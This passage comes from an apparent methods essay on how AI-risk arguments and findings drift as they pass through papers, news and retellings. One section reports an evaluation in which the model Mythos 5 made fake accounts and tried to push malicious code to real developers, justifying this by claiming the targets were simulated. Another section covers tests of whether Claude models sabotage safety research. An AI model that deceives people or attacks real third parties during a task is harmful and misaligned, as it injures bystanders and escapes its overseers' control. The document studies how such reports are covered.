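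Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, used the same method to trace two claims through 3,693 documents: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and that it accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. Between 60% and 80% of the citation chains ended in a document that had no supporting data or didn't contain the number. A United Nations report was cited directly at least six times for the 40% figure, which it doesn't contain.

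Puy and colleagues also measured changes in certainty. In 9% of the chains, a hedged figure became a firm one, as when "40–45%" turned into "40%". In about 8%, a firm figure became hedged. These changes nearly cancelled out, so there was little overall drift. A researcher who looked only for hardened claims would have wrongly concluded that figures tend to become firmer as they are retold.

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe would suit this method, because numbers are easy to search for and often come with conditions that a writer can drop. Coders would have to check dates, because a writer who gives the lower of Carlsmith's two estimates may be quoting the 2021 version accurately. A prediction that firms will take decades to adopt AI would be a good skeptical claim to compare with these estimates.

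### From papers to the news

Wright and colleagues measured how findings change between scientific papers and the news on a much larger scale. They began with 17,668 papers, 41,388 news articles and 733,755 tweets. People with relevant degrees compared findings from a paper with findings from a news story or tweet about it, and rated the similarity of the information on a scale of 1 to 5. The final dataset had 3,600 pairs rated by people and 2,400 that software had classed as clear matches or mismatches. Wright and colleagues trained a model on these ratings, applied it to more than a billion pairs and kept the 1.1 million that scored above 3.

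Press releases and science and technology outlets stayed closer to the papers than general news did. On Twitter, organizations were more faithful than individuals, while verified users and those with many followers changed the findings more. The most useful result for AI arguments is that journalists tended to make findings from the abstract sound less certain, but overstated findings from the limitations section. A study that compared news stories only with abstracts might conclude that journalists are cautious. Objections and exceptions to AI arguments also tend to appear late in a long text, so the source units should come from the whole document.

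The cutoff of 3 is a weakness because it may exclude the worst distortions. If a journalist changed a finding so much that the model scored the pair at 2, the pair dropped out of the analysis. One tweet about a paper on magnesium and disease risk said only that magnesium "saves lives". A study of AI arguments should keep such texts whenever a link shows where they came from.

### Why topic and sentiment counts don't measure drift

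The following three recent studies analyze what people publish about AI. They are useful for choosing which outlets and dates to study, but none of them traces an argument back to a source text.

- Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used software to group millions of newspaper articles and social media posts by topic and interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They identified three broad debates: how developers create AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and how people should use it, including whether to slow its development.
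- Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, examined 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health. The tone was generally positive and became more so between December 2022 and December 2024. Few items explained the risks thoroughly.
- Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 news articles from 27 countries and sorted the harms they mentioned into six categories. Societal risks were the most common and existential risks came fifth.

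Counting articles about AI catastrophe doesn't show whether the argument in them has drifted. Suppose the count rises from 100 to 200 a year, and half of the articles include the condition "if nobody learns to control such systems" in both years. Coverage has doubled, but the argument hasn't drifted. If the count instead stays at 100 while the number of articles with the condition falls from 50 to 20, the argument has drifted even though coverage hasn't changed.

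Sentiment scores also don't reliably show whether an argument has changed. Coverage can become more positive because journalists write more about medical uses of AI, even if nobody retells a risk argument differently. A retelling that changes "AI probably won't cause a catastrophe" to "AI won't cause a catastrophe" may have almost the same sentiment score as the original.

Allaham and colleagues also added a layer of retelling by having GPT-4o summarize the negative impacts in each article. They then classified the 47,731 summaries. The summaries work for counting kinds of harm, but a researcher who coded qualifiers in them would be measuring the model's changes along with the journalists'. Coding qualifiers requires the original articles, which can be hard to get. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, mainly because of paywalls and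 missing pages.

### How the cyber incident changed

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's October report, states in its abstract that during an evaluation, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who weren't involved in the task. Researchers can check headlines for three details from this claim: the test setting, the attempt and the real target.

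Three of the headlines below appeared in August, in The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), TechSpot's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* (2026) and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The others appeared in October, in Bot Mutiny, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) and Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026).

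| Headline | Test setting | Action | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hacker News | "in Testing" | "Tried to Backdoor" | "a Real Open-Source Project" |
| TechSpot | "during a cyber test" | "tried to deceive" | "real developers" |
| iTnews | "in UK cyber test" | "targeted" | "real developers" |
| XenoSpectrum | "During Safety Test" | "Used Fake Accounts to Push" | "a Real Developer" |
| Bot Mutiny | "in UK AISI Test" | "Used Fake Identities to Pressure" | "a GitHub Maintainer" |
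| Constantin | Not mentioned | "made fake accounts to push malware" | "real developers" |
| Tech Times UK | "Tests Flagged the Risk" | "Continuing Its Cyberattack" | "Real People" |

Five of the seven headlines make clear that the incident happened in a test. The clearest change is in Tech Times UK's headline, which says the AI continued its attack "even when" tests flagged the risk. Järviniemi and colleagues ran their follow-up experiments in simulated copies of the evaluation, but the headline could suggest that the model ignored a warning during the real attack. The line below the headline says only that the model "attempted" to submit the code.

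The plural "developers" is harder to classify. Only one maintainer received the malicious code in the run that most headlines describe, but AISI found 19 actions and wrote of "real people". Constantin's article uses the plural in its headline but "a real GitHub maintainer" in its browser-tab title. Researchers should save both titles and classify headlines separately from articles.

Reassuring claims also became more certain when retold. AISI wrote that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". The text of iTnews' article keeps this meaning, but its subheading begins "No damage done", which turns a lack of evidence of harm into a claim that there was no harm. The article also keeps the reassuring points that the developer refused the code and that the test conditions didn't reflect commercial use.

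Numbers can help identify a writer's source. AISI counted unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic reported 9 of 43, apparently because it counted only the runs with Mythos 5. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) must have taken its figure from Anthropic, directly or through someone else. A coder who compared the article with AISI's August report would see the rate rise from 8% to 21% and might record an exaggeration, although the writer had copied the number correctly.

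Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI describing actions "targeting" real people and organizations, whereas Anthropic wrote that the actions "impacted" them. A journalist who changed AISI's "targeting" to "impacted" would have strengthened the claim, but one who took "impacted" from Anthropic would not have.

In the October report, Järviniemi and colleagues write that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications for this. A skeptic might mention only the reasoning, which would make the attack sound like an honest mistake. Someone worried about AI might leave the reasoning out, which would make the model seem to have knowingly attacked real people. The codebook should therefore treat the reasoning and the invalid justifications as separate units.

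Seven headlines found by searching aren't a random sample, so they can't show whether the story became more alarming over time. The October writers also had new documents. XenoSpectrum's article is a translation of a Japanese one, so it is at least two steps from AISI's reports, while Bot Mutiny's appeared on the same day and links to the reports directly. The articles' dates therefore don't show how far each one is from the source.

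### A reassuring result from the same institute

AISI has also published a result that supports the other side. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* describes how researchers gave four Claude models AI safety research tasks and a chance to quietly undermine the work. In some tests the model started the task normally, and in others it had to continue work that already contained some sabotage. Clauday gives the main result as "no unprompted sabotage on any model", followed by the word "Zero."

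A coder should mark that unit as kept, since "zero" adds emphasis without changing the claim. If a later retelling drops "unprompted" and says "Claude doesn't sabotage safety research", the claim also covers the second kind of test, to which the zero doesn't apply. A writer could also generalize from four Claude models to all AI systems. The study included Mythos Preview, and citing its result as evidence about Mythos 5 would extend it to a different version.

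Both AISI documents provide evidence that people use as premises in arguments about AI catastrophe, though neither document argues for or against one. They are reasonable to compare because the same institute studied the same company's models in both. If journalists drop "in a test" more often than "unprompted", the reputation of the institute or the company is unlikely to be the reason. The difference could still be due to the length or drama of the two stories, so a full study would need many such pairs.

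### Other explanations for a change

Two people can arrive at the same words independently. The MemeTracker software grouped a remark by Obama in 2008 with one by McCain in 2007 because both had said that you can put lipstick on a pig. Stanford SNAP's *"Lipstick on a pig" phrase cluster* lists 61 versions. The bare phrase "lipstick on a pig" appeared 11,235 times, and the next most common version 1,051 times. The bare phrase is a common idiom that many people would have used anyway, so these counts don't show that people were shortening a quotation. Writers could likewise use "AI could escape human control" without taking it from a particular source. To estimate how many would have done so, a researcher can count the texts that used the phrase before the source came out. If it appeared in 40 texts a month before and 100 a month after, the source can account for at most about 60 a month, assuming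 nothing else changed.

A writer may also have combined several sources. In a separate post, Anthropic described four other incidents in which Claude reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. AISI had enabled access on purpose. If a columnist writes that a configuration error let Mythos 5 attack real people, they have probably merged the two stories. Before coding, researchers should list other sources on the same subject and the details that appear in only one of them.

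Some changes come from the original authors. AISI published its October investigation as a full paper, an abstract and a blog post, and a journalist may have read only the shortest. If the abstract omits a condition stated in the full paper, journalists who worked from the abstract didn't remove it. Coders should therefore first compare the authors' shorter versions with the full text, and report those losses separately.

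Most conversations leave no public record. A journalist may have learned about an argument over lunch, and a post may repeat an argument from a podcast without mentioning the podcast. Wright and colleagues' data has a related gap, since it includes only tweets that linked to a paper. Researchers can ask a sample of writers what they had read or heard before writing, and compare the answers with the lineage inferred from published text. Some people will have forgotten, but the comparison would show how often the published text suggests the wrong source.

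Finally, a language model may have written some or all of a text. This hardly mattered for the blogs of 2008, so rates of change from that period may not apply now. Researchers often can't tell from the text alone, and an article under a journalist's name may be a model's summary that the journalist edited. They can record any disclosure by the outlet and ask current models to write news stories from the same source. If published articles share unusual wording or omissions with these stories, models may have helped write them. But journalists can make the same changes independently, so the comparison can't prove that a model helped write a particular article.

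## What the results could show about public and expert debate

A study of retelling measures how much a retelling differs from the original, not whether either is right about AI. If an author writes that AI "might" take control and a retelling says it "will", the retelling distorts the argument, but AI may still take control. An argument with a false premise remains unsound even when it is repeated exactly. Evidence of drift is therefore a reason to distrust the retelling, but not to believe the opposite conclusion.

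Drift also differs from a straw man. Walton's *The straw man fallacy* analyzes the fallacy as misrepresenting someone's commitments in order to refute their argument. Drift can happen without that purpose, and supporters can cause it as easily as critics. A faithful retelling can also be unfair. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) discusses the "weak man", in which a critic accurately reports an argument but picks a poor one. A newspaper that always quoted the least careful skeptic word for word would have a fidelity of 1 but still mislead its readers about skeptics.

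### Four possible results

If risk arguments and skeptical arguments lose the same share of their units and change in strength by about the same amount, that would count against the claim that retelling itself favors one side, at least for the texts, retellers and instructions in the study. It wouldn't show that the public hears a balanced debate, because people may hear one argument far more often than the other. Equal losses could also have unequal consequences, which fidelity scores don't measure. Suppose a retelling drops the "unless" clause from both matched arguments. The risk argument then predicts a takeover even if developers find a dependable test for goals, which might lead to wasted precautions. The skeptical argument offers reassurance however fast firms adopt AI, which might lead people to miss a warning.

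If risk arguments become more alarming when retold, people who get them secondhand are hearing a stronger claim than the authors made, and editors would have good reason to check qualifiers. But the result wouldn't show that the authors are alarmists or that the public worries too much. For example, if an author puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, readers of the retellings might think the author said 30% and still worry less than the author does, because they put the chance at 2% themselves.

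If skeptical arguments become more dismissive when retold, the retellings understate how much skeptics concede. This result wouldn't show that the skeptics are complacent or wrong. The researcher also has to check how dismissive the source was. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about public risk assessment, criticizes a *Nature* editorial for describing concerns about AI as "fearmongering narratives". A journalist who attributes that phrase to *Nature* has quoted the editorial accurately.

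The last possibility is that members of the public leave out conditions that experts keep when retelling an argument. This would support asking specialists to check popular accounts, but it wouldn't show that the experts are right. The experts might also have supplied the conditions from memory, which researchers can check using the altered source texts.

"Expert" is also a loose category. In Field's survey, 63% of AI experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. The matched risk argument depends on this idea. A study should therefore report results by familiarity with the argument as well as by profession.

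Experts can also lose a distinction when they summarize their own work. Field's results section reports that 21% of respondents knew the concept well or fairly well, but the abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" it. But about 37% knew at least a little about it, and others knew only its name.

Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. This correlation is weak, and it could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

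### Complaints from both sides

Some people who take AI risk seriously complain that retelling turns a careful argument into a film plot. Field writes that public discussion often presents "cartoonish" versions of the concerns, giving *The Terminator* as the example, while the technical literature gets less attention. One survey respondent said the top misconception was that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Such a retelling may be more frightening than the original but easier to dismiss.

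Skeptics complain that speculation gets passed on as certainty. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She was objecting to the claim itself, not only to the way people repeat it. If the original author was already certain, coders will find that retelling did not make the claim sound more certain, and the complaint is about the argument rather than how it was retold.

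Skeptics similarly complain that "unlikely" or "gradual" becomes "nothing to worry about" when their arguments are retold. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, objected when readers took "normal technology" to mean mundane. The results of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, suggest what such a retelling would leave out. The study brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks in 2023. By the end, the median skeptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, compared with 20% for the concerned group. But one skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The skeptics also gave a median 30% chance that AI would cause severe harm, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

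| Complaint | Measurements that bear on it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A careful case becomes a film plot | Added units, lost premises and links, ratings of vividness | Retellings gain villains and scenes while losing reasons |
| Speculation becomes certainty | Codes for qualifiers and conditions, readers' estimates of the author's confidence | Qualifiers disappear or harden, and readers think the author was surer than the source text suggests |
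| "Unlikely" becomes "nothing to worry about" | The same measurements for skeptical arguments, plus a question about whether the author thinks the risk deserves attention | Readers think the author would ignore a risk that the author takes seriously |

These complaints don't contradict one another. A retelling that adds a killer robot and deletes "might" would support the first two at once.

### Asking authors to rate retellings

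Coders who compare texts may overlook a change that matters a great deal to the person who made the argument. To study expert debate, a researcher could ask several authors on each side to rate retellings of their own arguments. Supporters would write half of the retellings and critics the other half, all at the same length. Without knowing who wrote which, the authors would score each one from 0 ("this isn't my argument") to 10 ("I would sign this") and mark any sentence they reject.

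Here are some invented average scores:

| | Retellings by supporters | Retellings by critics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of risk arguments | 7.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Authors of skeptical arguments | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The second row shows that skeptics and their critics represent each other's arguments equally badly. A researcher who asked only the people who wrote the risk arguments might wrongly conclude that skeptics are unusually bad at this.

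Authors may prefer a retelling that improves on their argument to one that reproduces it accurately. The researcher can test for this by including some retellings that are more persuasive than the source text. If authors score those above an exact copy, their ratings partly measure persuasiveness as well as accuracy. Authors may also disown something they wrote, so coders should check every rejected sentence against the source.

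### Stating an argument one rejects

The other test asks researchers to write, from memory, an argument they reject. It is a version of the Ideological Turing Test, which the economist Bryan Caplan named. Writers pass if they state the other side's view so well that people who hold it can't tell they are pretending.

Each AI researcher could write a 120-word summary of a named argument they reject and another of one they accept. People who hold each view would then read the summaries in shuffled order and guess which ones came from their own side. Coders would separately compare each summary with the approved source, because a vague summary can sound authentic while leaving out all of the argument's conditions. Researchers should also say which premise of the rejected argument they disagree with. If the argument's author replies that it doesn't need that premise, the researcher has been criticizing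 a different argument.

Existing tests on other subjects give mixed results. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, recruited 600 people on opposite sides of arguments about Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. Each participant gave three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. An opponent's version passed if people who held the view agreed with it about as much as they did, on average, with reasons from their own side. About 54% passed for vaccines, 65% for Brexit and 71% for veganism. People who said they researched the topic or discussed it with opponents more often were no more likely to pass.

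The test behind those pass rates was somewhat lenient. Non-vegans gave their own side's reasons an average of 4.49 out of 7, so a vegan's version could pass with a rating of "neither agree nor disagree". When Brand and colleagues required a rating of "agree" or higher, only 32% of the vegans' versions passed. They also removed insults before the texts were rated. One writer described opponents of vaccination as "idiots" who expected to become magnetic, but the raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic". These edits kept the raters from guessing who wrote each text, but also removed part of the misrepresentation.

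Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an experiment in which 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican. About half were pretending. The 746 people who read the statements did no better than chance at spotting the pretenders, even when the writer claimed to belong to the reader's own party. A statistical model classified the statements correctly about 70% of the time, so the fakes differed from the real statements in ways that readers missed.

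In other studies, people imitated their opponents less well. Experimental History mentions work by Mike Yeomans in which people did poorly when they pretended to support or oppose Obamacare. Bet On It's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* covers a 1972 experiment by Dawes and colleagues. Hawks rejected 16 of 40 hawkish statements written by doves as too extreme, compared with 11 of 40 written by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of 40 dovish statements written by hawks and 8 of 40 written by fellow doves. The description calls the doves' exaggeration significant, but a simple comparison of 16 and 11 out of 40 gives a p-value of about 0.24.

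The closest evidence on AI comes from Rosenberg and colleagues. Participants summarized each other's views in video calls every two weeks, and at the end they listed the best three arguments for each side. The lists mostly matched, but the concerned group's summary of the skeptics had no heading for two of the skeptics' six arguments: that 2100 is too soon, and that there isn't enough evidence that AI systems will want to harm large numbers of people. Skeptics were also much more likely than the concerned group to list the need for caution about unlikely but extreme dangers as one of the best arguments for concern.

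This is moderate evidence that people can understand an argument about AI and still reject it. But the research team judged whether the lists matched, and nobody asked participants whether the other side had understood them, though some volunteered that it hadn't. The skeptics had also spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants 31 hours, far more than most critics spend on an opposing argument.

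Researchers shouldn't define success in these tests as agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done joint research with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. If AI researchers can state each other's arguments accurately and still disagree, better summaries alone probably won't end the dispute.

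### Hearing an argument from several people

Chains are limited as models of public debate because each person hears only one version. *It happened to a friend of a friend* (Altay, Claidière and Mercier, 2020) examined what difference this makes for rumors. Participants imagined a friend telling them, for example, that a bear had escaped from the zoo, according to another friend whose father worked there. They then wrote what they would tell their best friend, who asked how they knew.

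In the larger of two such experiments, people who had received a credible source, such as the zoo worker, left it out in 36.5% of cases, while people who hadn't received one invented one in only 3.1%. When Altay and colleagues used these rates to simulate long chains, most rumors ended up with a vague attribution such as "a friend told me".

They then simulated 1,000 people who each heard the rumor from several others. At the start, 20% attributed it to a credible friend of a friend. In the experiments, people who received that attribution passed it on 45% of the time. If x is the share of people who use the attribution, p is the chance of passing it on and n is the number of people each person hears from, the share in the next generation is roughly:

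x′ = 1 − (1 − px)ⁿ

| Sources per person (n) | Share after many generations, with p = 0.45 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | About 64% |
| 4 | About 86% |

The attribution survives only if n × p is greater than 1, where n is the number of sources each person hears and p is the chance that a retelling keeps the attribution. With one source per person, the share of people who know the attribution falls from 20% to 9% and then to 4%, but with three sources it rises.

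The same could happen to a condition in an AI argument. If each reteller has a 45% chance of keeping "unless developers find a dependable test", the condition would survive five steps in about 2% of chains. In a public where everyone hears the argument from three people, the condition could stay in circulation indefinitely. A chain study can estimate p, the chance that a reteller keeps the condition, but the researcher would need a survey or data on what people read to estimate n, the number of people each person hears the argument from.

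Even with both numbers, the prediction could fail for several reasons:

- **The sources may not be independent.** Three articles based on the same press release will probably all lack the same condition, so reading all three is little better than reading one.
- **Some units may have a very low p.** If retellers keep a condition only 10% of the time, people would need more than ten sources each. Several sources can make up for scattered losses more easily than for a condition that nearly everyone drops.
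- **Versions may compete.** In the simulation, a version without the attribution never displaces one that has it. Someone who hears "AI will escape" three times and "AI might escape" once may well repeat the "will".

Retelling can also preserve mistakes. Retellers in the simulation kept dropping a link from the attribution, so they always described the zoo worker as a friend's father, however many people the rumor had passed through. That attribution made the rumor more believable. In the first experiment, people rated its plausibility at an average of 4.11 out of 7 with that attribution and 3.43 when it came from just "a friend", although the difference was smaller in a repeat. A made-up detail about an AI system could also last because it makes a claim more believable.

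### What a secondhand reader can do

A reader who knows only a retelling can't recover the original wording by subtracting the average drift. Suppose that 60 of 100 original authors wrote "might" and 40 wrote "will", and that retellers change a third of the "mights" to "will" but leave every "will" alone. Of the 60 retellings that say "will", 20 started as "might". The reader of one of these retellings knows there is a one in three chance that its original said "might", but not whether it did.

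Checking the source is much more informative, and it doesn't require reading a whole book. The reader can look for the conclusion and any "if", "unless" or "as long as" attached to it. For example, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* opens by summarizing the view that AI is normal technology, including the condition that people must research safety and regulate AI properly. Someone who saw only the headline would miss that condition and learn nothing about the reasons on the other side.

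A reader who can't check a retelling has little reason to rely on how confident it sounds, because the retold forecasts lost most of the information about their reliability. A second account helps most when its writer worked from the original.

Judging a whole position by a weak retelling would also be a mistake. People find it convenient to assume that the best advocates of a view they dislike are hardly better than its ordinary supporters (Econlib, 2015). A reader who has heard only that "the robots will rise up", or only that "it's all hype", hasn't yet heard that position argued well enough to reject it. A reader whose opinion rests on a retelling that turns out to be distorted should go back to roughly what they thought before they heard it.
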